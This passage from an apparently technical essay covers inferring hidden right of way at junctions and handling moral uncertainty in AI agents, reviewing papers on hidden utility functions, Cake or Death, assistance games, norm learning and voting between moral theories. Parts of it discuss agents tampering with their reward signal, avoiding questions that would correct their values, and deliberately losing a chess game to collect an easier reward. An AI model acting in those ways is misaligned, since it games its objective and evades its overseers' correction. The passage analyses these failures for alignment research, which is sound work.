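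Expert judgement is available where data are not, but it reflects what the expert expects to happen. A driving instructor may remember that drivers without priority nearly always slow, but forget that careful drivers with priority slow too. If the true probabilities of slowing are 0.9 for drivers without priority and 0.8 for careful drivers with it, seeing a careful driver slow raises the belief that they lack priority only from 0.5 to 0.53. Asking experts for both probabilities helps, as does asking separately about busy roads, side roads and bad weather.

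The remaining source of evidence is drivers' own reports. In *Driver Behaviour in Intersections*, Björklund and Åberg (2005) asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield at ten imaginary crossings. They told the drivers that no road was a major road, so the rule of priority to the right always applied. The answers depended a good deal on the direction of the other car, but they still varied from one crossing to another. These reports may differ from what drivers do.

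Asking people who has right of way measures how well they understand the rule. Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, showed drivers videos of a T-junction where three cars arrive together and German law gives priority to none of them, because each driver must give way to one of the others. Most participants wrongly gave priority to one car, usually the one approaching from the right, apparently because they applied only one of the two relevant rules. The paper also cites a survey by the German motoring club ADAC in which only 70% correctly answered a question about priority to the right. A designer who treated the majority answer as the law would be wrong about the deadlock. A variable limited to "mine" and "theirs" could not represent the correct answer, which is that no car has priority.

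### Repeated looks at the same driver

Right of way affects a car's speed only through its driver, who judges who has priority and then decides what to do. Slowing is therefore evidence of what the driver intends, and only indirectly of who has right of way. Deliberate signals have the same weakness. In a left-turn example in *DriveFoundry* (2026), the car must not assume that an oncoming driver who flashes the headlights is giving way, since the flash may be a warning.

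This indirectness matters most when the car looks twice. The belief of 0.877 after two sightings of slowing assumes that the sightings are independent once right of way is fixed, but both are of the same driver. In the extreme case, a driver who slows once always slows again, and one who keeps speed always keeps it. The second sighting then adds no information, and the belief stays at 0.727.

The effect on the car's results is large. Suppose the car looks once and yields if it sees the other car keep its speed. If it sees the other car slow, it looks again and goes only if it sees slowing a second time. It needs the second look in 55% of encounters, so the average penalty for looking is 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.39.

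| | Independent looks | Driver always repeats the first behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goes when right of way is mine | 0.5 × 0.64 = 32% of encounters | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |
| Goes when right of way is theirs | 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5% | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
| Average reward, after the cost of looking | 3.2 − 2.25 − 0.39 = 0.56 | 4.0 − 7.5 − 0.39 = −3.89 |

A designer who assumed independence would expect to gain 0.56 per encounter but would lose 3.9. The car would also take the other driver's turn more than three times as often as the designer expected.

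Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) address the same problem with robot cameras in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*. They point out that a stationary robot looking at a still scene learns nothing new after a handful of images. The detector's outputs are independent given both the object and its surroundings, but not given the object alone. A full model of the surroundings would be too large to compute with, so Velez and colleagues keep a history of past measurements and learn how strongly measurements from nearby viewpoints agree.

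At the junction the missing variable is small enough to add. Let the other driver intend either to wait or to go, and keep that intention throughout the encounter. Suppose that drivers intend to wait with probability 0.875 when right of way is "mine" and 0.25 when it is "theirs". A driver who intends to wait shows slowing on 90% of looks, and one who intends to go shows it on 10%. A single look then has the original probabilities, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Later looks behave differently:

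| Sightings of slowing | "Mine", independent looks | "Mine", with intention | Driver intends to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.990 |
| 5, if the car could look that often | 0.993 | 0.778 | more than 0.999 |

After two sightings, the car can assign a 99% probability to the other driver intending to wait, but only 77% to having right of way itself. Its belief in "mine" cannot exceed 0.778 however many sightings it makes, because a quarter of drivers who have priority intend to wait anyway. A planner using the independent model would wrongly treat near-certainty about the driver's intention as near-certainty about who has right of way.

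Chandiramani (2017), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles in Urban Situations*, uses a separate model, a Bayesian network, to estimate other drivers' behaviour from the scene. A POMDP then uses the estimate to choose the car's speed at junctions without signals. That model stops at drivers' intentions, whereas here intention is an intermediate step in inferring right of way.

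Correlation also reduces how much independent data a designer has. Wang and colleagues train on 2,196 video frames taken a tenth of a second apart, but these come from only 36 lane-change conflicts, with 61 frames for each. Their network also multiplies the probabilities of relative speed, relative acceleration, distance and social value orientation as if they were independent given intention. All four come from the motion of the same two cars, so its estimate of intention will tend to be overconfident.

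### People's reasons

Some recent work on automated driving focuses on the reasons behind an intention. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that models trained to imitate drivers copy their outward behaviour but not the reasons that justify it. One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation is that "you cannot fully understand a person by observing only their behaviour".

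The dissertation builds on meaningful human control, a philosophical account that grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. The account's tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Its tracing condition requires an identifiable person who understands the system, can influence it and can answer for what it does. When an automated car slows at a pedestrian crossing, tracking requires that it do so because of considerations such as the duty to avoid harm, and tracing requires a responsible designer or supervising driver.

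Suryana uses four levels of reasons from earlier work: normative (protecting life), strategic (how much risk to accept), tactical (whether a gap is large enough) and operational (when to brake). Interviews with experts on automated vehicles suggested that reasons at several levels often apply at once and that their importance depends on the situation. This matters for the junction's 0.8 and 0.3 because a driver may slow for different reasons: the law gives the other car priority, the driver is in no hurry, or the gap looks tight. Only the first reason involves right of way, but the car detects the same change of speed in all three cases.

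The Delft work specifies the relevant people's reasons in advance, rather than estimating hidden reasons with a belief. It turns these reasons into scores and adds a supervisory layer that checks the car's behaviour against them. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) scores three interests: a policymaker's in compliance with the rules, a driver's in saving time and a cyclist's in comfort. The baseline controller kept strictly to the rules and neglected the driver and the cyclist, while the supervised version balanced the three interests better. This approach is useful where everyone's reasons are known. If the car is unsure whether the cyclist is uncomfortable, a score without a probability doesn't represent that uncertainty, but a hidden variable could.

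Researchers have also tested how far reasons can be detected in data. *CARE Drive* (2026) checks whether the driving decisions of vision-language models, which take both images and text, change systematically when the models receive explicit human reasons. This provides evidence of how the models respond to reasons, but doesn't reveal a nearby driver's reasons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies people, combining behavioural measurements with questionnaires for two ways of sharing control between a driver and an automated system. Suryana's summary of the simulator work reports that driving data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing.

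### Factors on which no observation bears

Right of way is not directly observed, but slowing is evidence about it because slowing is more likely under one value than under the other. For some hidden factors, the available observations are equally likely under every value, so they don't help to infer the factor. If drivers at a certain junction slowed with probability 0.6 whoever had priority, seeing a driver slow would leave the belief at 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5, and so would seeing a hundred more.

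*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) represents the extreme case, in which the agent learns nothing about any part of the state, by giving the model a single possible observation. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) studies the opposite condition, called $\gamma$-observability, under which different beliefs must predict clearly different observations:

$$\lVert Ob-Ob'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1\quad\text{for all beliefs } b, b'$$

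Here $Ob$ is the list of observation probabilities under belief $b$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. In the original junction example, certainty of "mine" and certainty of "theirs" differ by 2, and their predictions differ by |0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7| = 1, so $\gamma$ is 0.5. A mistaken starting belief tends to lose its influence as evidence comes in if $\gamma$ is above zero, but if $\gamma$ is zero, there can be mistakes that further observations will never correct.

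The model with intention has $\gamma=0$ over its full hidden state, because "mine, and the driver will wait" predicts the same looks as "theirs, and the driver will wait". The belief about right of way still changes, but only through what the car learns about the driver's intention. The ceiling of 0.778 depends only on the starting belief and the designer's figures of 0.875 and 0.25, and nothing the car sees in an encounter can show that these are wrong.

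If no observation bears on right of way, the starting belief decides what the car does. At 0.5, going is worth −20 on average, so the car should yield. At 0.9, going is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so a designer who chooses that value has in effect permitted the car to go first in every encounter. It is better to base the starting belief on counts from comparable junctions, state it as an assumption and check what the car would do under other plausible values. Where the stakes justify it, the designer can add a different kind of observation, such as a legal map of the junction. For the tracing condition, this could mean interviewing the supervising driver, since driving data alone will not establish whether that person understands the system.

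### Checking the beliefs against labelled cases

The car's beliefs are calibrated if they match frequencies. Among all encounters in which the car assigns about 0.73 to "mine", right of way should be "mine" in about 73%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

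Such a test can expose the false assumption of independence if it covers more than one look. Suppose there are 1,000 encounters with drivers who always behave the same way on both looks. About 550 show slowing on the first look. The car's belief of 0.727 implies that 400 of these are "mine", which is correct. After the second look, its belief for the same 550 encounters rises to 0.877, which implies that 482 are "mine", but the true number is still 400. Good calibration is not enough on its own, however, because a car that never updated and always reported 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated if half the encounters were "mine".

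The test requires knowing who really had right of way. If overhead cameras record who arrived first and the law is clear, software can derive the answer. Otherwise people have to label the encounters, and they may disagree.

Machine-learning projects commonly treat the majority label as the truth. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this can penalise a model whose probabilities exactly match how people's judgements divide. For each sentence pair in their dataset, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Measured against the majority label, the perfect model had an expected calibration error of 0.25, worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14. Its top answer always matched the majority, so a confidence of 60% or 70% counted as an error even though it matched the share of people who chose that answer.

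Correcting a model's supposed error against majority labels can do harm. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial data set in which one group of cases had labels split 70 to 30. The model was corrected with temperature scaling, a standard method that sharpens or softens all of a model's probabilities by a single factor. The error against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against labels drawn from the actual split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. At the junction, suppose seven out of ten labellers say "mine" and 0.7 is the right probability. Going is then worth 7 − 15 = −8. Calibrating to the majority pushes the belief towards 1, where going appears to be worth +10.

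The fix is to calibrate against the whole spread of labels, which does not require retraining the model. In tests by Tao and colleagues, this cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, and one randomly drawn label per case worked as well as the full spread for fitting the temperature. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which studied judgements of how severe cyberbullying messages are, ordinary temperature scaling closed half the gap to the annotators' spread of labels, and a small correction fitted to that spread closed most of the rest.

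For right of way, though, the spread of labels is the correct target only when the question has no definite answer. Under German law, nobody has priority in the three-car deadlock, but most of Strelau and Deml's participants got this wrong. Software calibrated to their labels would reproduce the mistake. High agreement between labellers would not rule out such a mistake, since people who misapply the same rule agree with one another.

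When right of way is derived from other facts, labellers can avoid this problem by recording which car arrived first and where each was heading, and leaving the verdict to a rule that a traffic lawyer has checked. De Ceunynck and colleagues collected much of their data in a similar way. An observer recorded arrival order and approach behaviour on a standard form, a second observer independently coded 113 of the 483 interactions, and they could check most of the variables against video. If labellers still disagree about arrival order, their doubt is about a fact, and the car can represent it as a probability. If lawyers disagree about the rule, their split measures opinion on an unsettled question, and a designer who uses it as the probability of "mine" has to justify that choice.

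## When the moral standard itself is hidden

The −50 in the junction example is a moral judgement, and a designer may think it equally likely that the right figure is −2. If the car's belief in "mine" is 0.5, going is worth −20 under the first standard and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = +4 under the second, so the car should yield under the first and go under the second.

The designer can make the standard a hidden variable too. The car then assigns a probability to each candidate standard and uses these probabilities to average their values. Here the average is −8, so the car yields. This works well only if the car can observe evidence about the standard and the candidates measure value in the same units.

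### A hidden utility function

Abel and colleagues treat the true ethical utility function as hidden state, and their agent can identify it only from indirect evidence. If $x$ is the ordinary state of the world and $u$ is the true utility function, the full state is $s=(x,u)$ and the reward is

$$R\big((x,u),a\big)=u(x,a)$$

The agent knows this formula but not $u$, so it maximises the average over its belief about $u$. Abel and colleagues expect existing methods to supply the observation model. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from how they act. Others learn from human feedback or from instructions in ordinary language.

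They also reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection that a capable reward-maximising agent would cheat by altering its own reward signal. The objection applies to an agent whose goal is to receive reward signals. An agent that knows its reward function instead tries to maximise the function's value for the actual state, which tampering with the signal does not change.

### Armstrong's problem

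The proposal was a response to Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, who studied agents that learn their values while acting on them. His agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u}u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far, $w$ is a possible world (a full account of what happens) and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function.

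In his example, called Cake or Death after a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard, an agent gives equal probability to two moral views. On one, baking people cakes is right and each cake is worth 1. On the other, killing people is right and each death is worth 1. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also first ask someone which view is correct, without penalty, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

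A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it will either bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5, or kill three people, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, with a value of 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

Armstrong's formula avoids that mistake but allows another. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it will kill, for a utility of 1.5. It therefore avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows. If it could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, it would be eager to hear the same answer, and would even give up some utility to get it.

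To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no action change the agent's expected opinion about which utility function is correct, given any fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

He calls the principle "conservation of expected ethics". It includes the fact $h$ to handle statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make cake or death, three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It expects 1.5, because it will choose the easier option. If a reliable source then tells it that the harder option is the moral one, its expectation falls to 1. An agent that foresees this will avoid the source, even though its overall probabilities for cake and death would stay at 0.5 each.

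Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and he thought the condition might be too strong to be useful. He turned to an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, it receives a constant that cancels the change in its expected utility. If its expected utility falls from 1.5 under $u$ to 1 under $v$, the constant is 0.5. Such an agent has no reason to resist a change of values, but Abel and colleagues point out that it also has no reason to learn what is ethical.

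They give two reasons why their POMDP avoids the problem. First, the objective stays fixed while the agent's estimate of it changes, so the agent cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information. Second, the true utility function is a hidden fact that affects what the agent observes. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must already believe that baking is right, and it then values killing at 0 whether or not it asks. The same applies to the mixed statement, because if the source is certain to report that the harder option is moral, the agent's belief already excludes the cases where the easier one is moral.

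A commenter on *Cake, or death!*, an earlier forum post about the problem, had suggested much the same thing. If a "world" specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might choose, it already contains the answer to a question the agent never asks, so the problem seems to disappear.

This defence works only if the answer is evidence of a standard that is already fixed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who lets a parent's answer decide between banking, where the reward is 10, and medicine, where it is 1. If the mother is sure to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on the environment. Asking a parent meets this condition if the parents always agree, because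 the answer then reveals something already settled.

A POMDP also has this property if no action can change the hidden standard. Without that restriction the problem returns, as another of the paper's examples shows. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if its side loses instead. Whether or not it does this, there is a one-half chance that the reward is for a white win, so its expected objective does not change. The agent will still make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Abel and colleagues' version of Cake or Death meets the restriction because no action, including asking, can change which view is right.

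### Cake or Death as a POMDP

Abel and colleagues use three states. In the first, baking is right; in the second, killing is right; and in the third, the problem is over. Asking reveals whether baking or killing is right, and doing either one ends the problem.

| | Baking is right | Killing is right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake one cake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill three people | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
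| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent sensibly asks, but its behaviour is less reassuring when it can't. If $p$ is the agent's probability that killing is right, baking has an expected value of $1-p$ and killing has an expected value of $3p$, so the agent kills once $p$ passes 1/4. At $p=0.3$, it thinks killing is probably wrong but still kills three people, because the expected value of killing is 0.9 and that of baking is only 0.7.

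One cause is that the example does not penalise killing when killing is wrong. If each wrongful death carried a penalty of 10, killing would have an expected value of $3p-30(1-p)$, and the agent would kill only if $p$ were above 31/34, about 0.91. The other cause is that the two views share one scale, so a death on the view that favours killing counts for as much as a cake on the view that favours baking.

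Abel and colleagues write that their agent gathers information only when the drawbacks are not too great, so it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. But with a small enough penalty for wrongful harm, the same calculation that leads the agent to kill at 0.3 could also lead it to run the experiments.

### Comparing moral theories

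The threshold of 1/4 would change if the designer measured cakes in different units. If the designer multiplies the utility of a cake by $k$, the agent kills only when $3p>k(1-p)$, or $p>k/(k+3)$. For $k=3$ the threshold is 0.5, and for $k=30$ it is 0.91. Under the cake view alone, the best actions are the same for every positive $k$, even when the outcomes are uncertain, so that view does not determine the threshold.

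Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) object in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that if one moral theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", averaging over the theories gives the second undue weight. They doubt that any common scale can compare theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges actions by the well-being they produce, and deontology, which judges them by rules and duties.

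Some candidate standards do share a scale, however. The two standards for the junction agree that taking a rightful turn is worth 10 and disagree only about the penalty for taking someone else's turn, so averaging the two penalties to −8 makes sense. Ecoffet and Lehman, following the philosopher William MacAskill, also average comparable theories and use other methods for the rest.

Another reply is to choose a scale that is fair to the theories. Under what Ecoffet and Lehman call Proportional Say, a theory's influence should depend on its credence (the probability that the agent or its designer gives it), not on the size of its numbers. One way to do this is to divide each theory's values by their spread. In Cake or Death, each view's preferred action then scores +1 and the other −1, and the threshold becomes 0.5 for every $k$. But rescaling removes the 3 as well as the $k$, so if more really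 was at stake on one view than on the other, the numbers no longer show it.

Averaging seems sound when the candidate moral standards are versions of one standard that differ on a particular value. Averaging rival theories requires choosing a common scale for them, and that choice is itself a moral judgement, which designers should state as openly as they would a penalty.

### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues' second dilemma mostly avoids this difficulty, because both candidates describe what one person values. An object is trapped in a room that may be on fire, and its owner sends a robot to fetch it. The robot doesn't know whether the owner cares more about the object or about the robot. The short route gives a reward of 10 if the object is safe, but in a fire it destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire and gives a reward of 6, but the object has a 0.05 chance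 of burning in the meantime. The penalty for losing the object is 10. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 if the owner prefers the robot and 5 if the owner prefers the object. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5.

If there is no fire, the short route is worth 10 whatever the owner prefers, so the robot has no reason to ask. If there is a fire, the paper values the long route at 5.7, and the short route at −11 if the owner prefers the robot or 6.5 if the owner prefers the object. Abel and colleagues conclude that in this case the robot should ask which the owner prefers, then take the short route if the answer is the object and the long route otherwise.

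Their own values do not support this at even odds. Let $q$ be the probability that the owner prefers the object. With no discounting, asking is worth

$$-0.5+5.7(1-q)+6.5q=5.2+0.8q$$

This is more than 5.7 only if $q$ exceeds 0.625. At even odds asking is worth 5.6, so the robot should take the long route without asking. Discounting lowers the value of asking further, and with a discount factor below about 0.954 asking is never the better choice.

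The listed values also treat the loss of the object inconsistently. The 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the 10-point penalty in the 5% of cases where the object burns. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which includes neither credit nor a penalty for the object when the fire destroys the robot. The 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which gives full credit for the object even when the robot is lost. To recompute the values, someone has to decide whether the object survives when the robot doesn't.

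| | Values in the paper | Object survives | Object is lost with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Short route, owner prefers robot | −11 | −4 | −18 |
| Short route, owner prefers object | 6.5 | 6.5 | −7.5 |
| Ask first, at even odds | 5.6 | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| Best choice at even odds | Long route | Ask | Long route |

If the object survives the loss of the robot, asking beats the long route once $q$ exceeds about 0.385, so Abel and colleagues' advice is right at even odds. If the object is lost with the robot, the long route is best whatever the owner prefers, and the model doesn't need a variable for the owner's preference. Whether the robot should ask about values therefore depends on what happens to the object, which the rewards don't specify.

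### Assistance games

The owner in Burning Room only answers questions, whereas *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human a second player in what is now often called an assistance game. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that the human knows and the robot does not. Both players receive the same reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. The robot aims to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it aims for that person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

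In one of their examples, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's choice yields 0.04 less at first but raises the total from 47.84 to 51.

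This is a problem for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it.

They also prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single POMDP, in which the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But each "action" in this POMDP is a plan that specifies what the human would do for every value of $\theta$, so three human actions and ten values of $\theta$ give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ plans. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also drops the assumption that the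 human is perfectly rational.

In an assistance game, the robot learns one person's reward function, which may leave out what that person owes to others. If an automated car learned only from a passenger in a hurry, it might correctly infer that the passenger doesn't mind taking another driver's turn. Abel and colleagues say it is an open problem who should teach an ethical agent and how the agent should handle teachers who disagree. They suggest either making one person responsible for all the teaching or having the agent learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. The second option requires comparing values across people, which raises the same question of scale as comparing theories.

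### Learning shared norms

An agent can also learn the hidden standard from a whole community. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) treat this standard as a set of norms that most people follow while pursuing their own interests. Their simulated agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. One possible norm forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

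The learner considers 68 candidate norms. For each norm $\nu$, it revises its probability after seeing another agent take action $a$ in state $s$ after history $h$:

$$P'(\nu)\propto\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\,P(\nu),\qquad \pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\propto\exp Q^{\nu}(s,a)$$

$Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ measures how good the action is for someone who follows the norm. Passing up apples on someone else's land is sensible if there is a norm against taking them and odd if there isn't, so an agent's restraint is evidence for the norm. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, and it updates its belief in each candidate norm as if that norm were the only one.

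Ideally, the learner would weight the penalty for breaking each norm by the probability that the norm exists. But 68 candidate norms can form about $3\times10^{20}$ possible sets, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, the learner obeys every norm whose probability is above a fixed level. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for some number of steps and then draws again. Sampling encourages the learner to try out norms it is unsure of.

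Thresholding ignores the stakes of a particular case. Suppose a car is 90% sure that local custom gives another driver priority. If the threshold is 0.95, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned, the car ignores the custom and goes. With the rewards from the junction example, the expected reward of going would be 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44.

In the main learning test, one newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that did not plan with a model of the world had needed millions. The exception was the farmers' duty to pay their cleaners in apples. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave only a 0.4 probability that this duty existed. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence against the duty.

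The newcomer also accepted many norms that nobody followed. On average it found 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of roughly thirteen. Some false norms arose from the environment. The cleaners kept the river from becoming very dirty, so agents inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. Others overlapped, such as two versions of a rule with different pollution levels. An automated car could make the first kind of mistake if it inferred a ban on something drivers never need to do.

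Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms survive when newcomers replace older agents. A ban on eating too many apples survived, even with lifespans of only 50 steps. Obligations died out, and extending lifespans to 600 steps did not reliably prevent this. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few examples to watch. Sampling probably made the problem worse, since an agent that drew a new set of norms every ten steps could abandon an obligation halfway through. When three agents started with no norms, they converged on shared ones, but many served no purpose.

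The experienced group collected more reward and ruined fewer apple fields with its five norms than without them. But the method estimates only which norms a community practises, not whether those norms are useful or just. If local drivers habitually refused to give way to cyclists, it would infer that no norm protects cyclists.

### Voting between theories

Where theories share no scale, Ecoffet and Lehman replace averaging with a vote. They test two voting systems in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. In one of them, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a separate sub-agent, which is trained by reinforcement learning to get the best results by that theory. The sub-agents have equal voting budgets, which they use at every step to vote for or against each available action. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.

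Nash voting is fair in that every theory has an equal budget, but it rewards tactical voting. Suppose three actions score 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 9 and 10 under another. The second action is an obvious compromise, yet each sub-agent does best by putting all its votes on its favourite, so the compromise cannot win. A sub-agent whose theory has little at stake also has no reason to hold back votes. Ecoffet and Lehman found that training often failed to reach a stable equilibrium.

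Their alternative, variance voting, calculates each theory's preferences directly, which rules out tactical voting. It divides each theory's values by their typical spread across actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. A theory therefore has more influence in states where its values differ more across actions, and in the example above the middle action wins. The values must be calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep following the compromise policy. They would be too optimistic if they were calculated as if each theory alone controlled later decisions.

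Variance voting has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the agent will not take can reverse its decision. Suppose the agent in Cake or Death has a credence of 0.55 in the view that favours killing, and cannot ask. With two actions available, killing scores 0.10 and baking −0.10, so the agent kills. Now add a third action worth 0 on the cake view and −30 on the killing view. This action scores worst, but it greatly widens the spread of values on the killing view, which shrinks the gap between baking and killing on that view. Baking now scores 0.97 and killing 0.12, so the agent bakes.

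Some defect of this kind is unavoidable. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can ignore irrelevant options, respect unanimous preferences and avoid giving one voter all the power. Ecoffet and Lehman think that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can override unanimous preferences, though they have not proved this.

In both systems, the designer or a survey of the people affected sets the credences, which then stay fixed. The agent never learns which theory is right, so it would gain nothing by asking. Ecoffet and Lehman defer learning the credences from experience to future work.

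### Hypothetical retrospection

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses a multi-moral MDP in which each theory has its own way of evaluating outcomes, with a number for well-being or a yes or no for breaking a rule. Stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed. To choose between policies, the paper adapts hypothetical retrospection instead of using averages or votes. In this procedure, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

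An outcome counts against a policy if, according to some moral theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects beforehand. Because of the second condition, bad luck alone does not count against a reasonable choice. The outcome also does not count under that theory if the policy is better according to a higher-ranked theory. For each policy, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count against it, separately for each theory. The paper calls this total the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest total.

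The paper's test case is an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In the simple version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving until it arrives is 16%. If he steals at once, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death is scored as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4.

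A utilitarian would therefore steal. Now rank utilitarianism equally with an absolute ban on stealing, and compare just those two policies. The 84% of cases in which Hal dies waiting count against waiting, since stealing might have saved everyone and had the better prospects. Under the ban, every outcome of stealing counts against it, for a total of 1. Hal should wait. (The paper's formula also multiplies by the number of arguments against each outcome, which raises the total for stealing further and leaves waiting at 0.84.)

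The paper's experiment uses a longer version, with ten-minute steps and a delivery after 200 minutes. Hal's risk of death is 0.6 at each step without insulin, and Carla's is 0.1 once hers is gone. Hal may be arrested on the way, and he can leave money for the insulin he takes.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
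| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's, Carla's and a ban on stealing, equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's and a ban on stealing without compensation, equal; Carla's lower | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Stealing now wins even with the ban. Hal is almost certain to die if he waits, and he often dies before he reaches the insulin, so the ban applies to fewer outcomes. The paper presents the last row as a partial recovery from 0.237, but that row also ranks Carla's welfare lower, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

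The paper attributes the 0.109 to cases in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but this conflicts with its second condition. No other policy offered Hal better prospects, so his death cannot count against stealing. The figure must therefore come from cases in which Carla dies, which also explains why it drops to 0 when Hal's welfare ranks first.

Hypothetical retrospection does not need to convert theft into units of well-being, and a person can read the arguments behind each decision. But it still compares theories when it adds probabilities across those ranked equally. In the two-hour version, an outcome in which Hal breaks the law counts as much as one in which he dies avoidably. Ranking one theory above another removes that equivalence but produces extreme results. When Carla's welfare comes first, Hal must accept almost certain death to spare her any risk. Like the voting systems,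 the method gives the agent no way to learn which theory is correct.

### Whether observations can reveal moral truth

Only approaches that treat the moral standard as hidden state let the agent learn about it. They need an observation model that links the standard to something the agent can detect. In Cake or Death, Abel and colleagues provide this link by assuming that the companion's answer is always correct.

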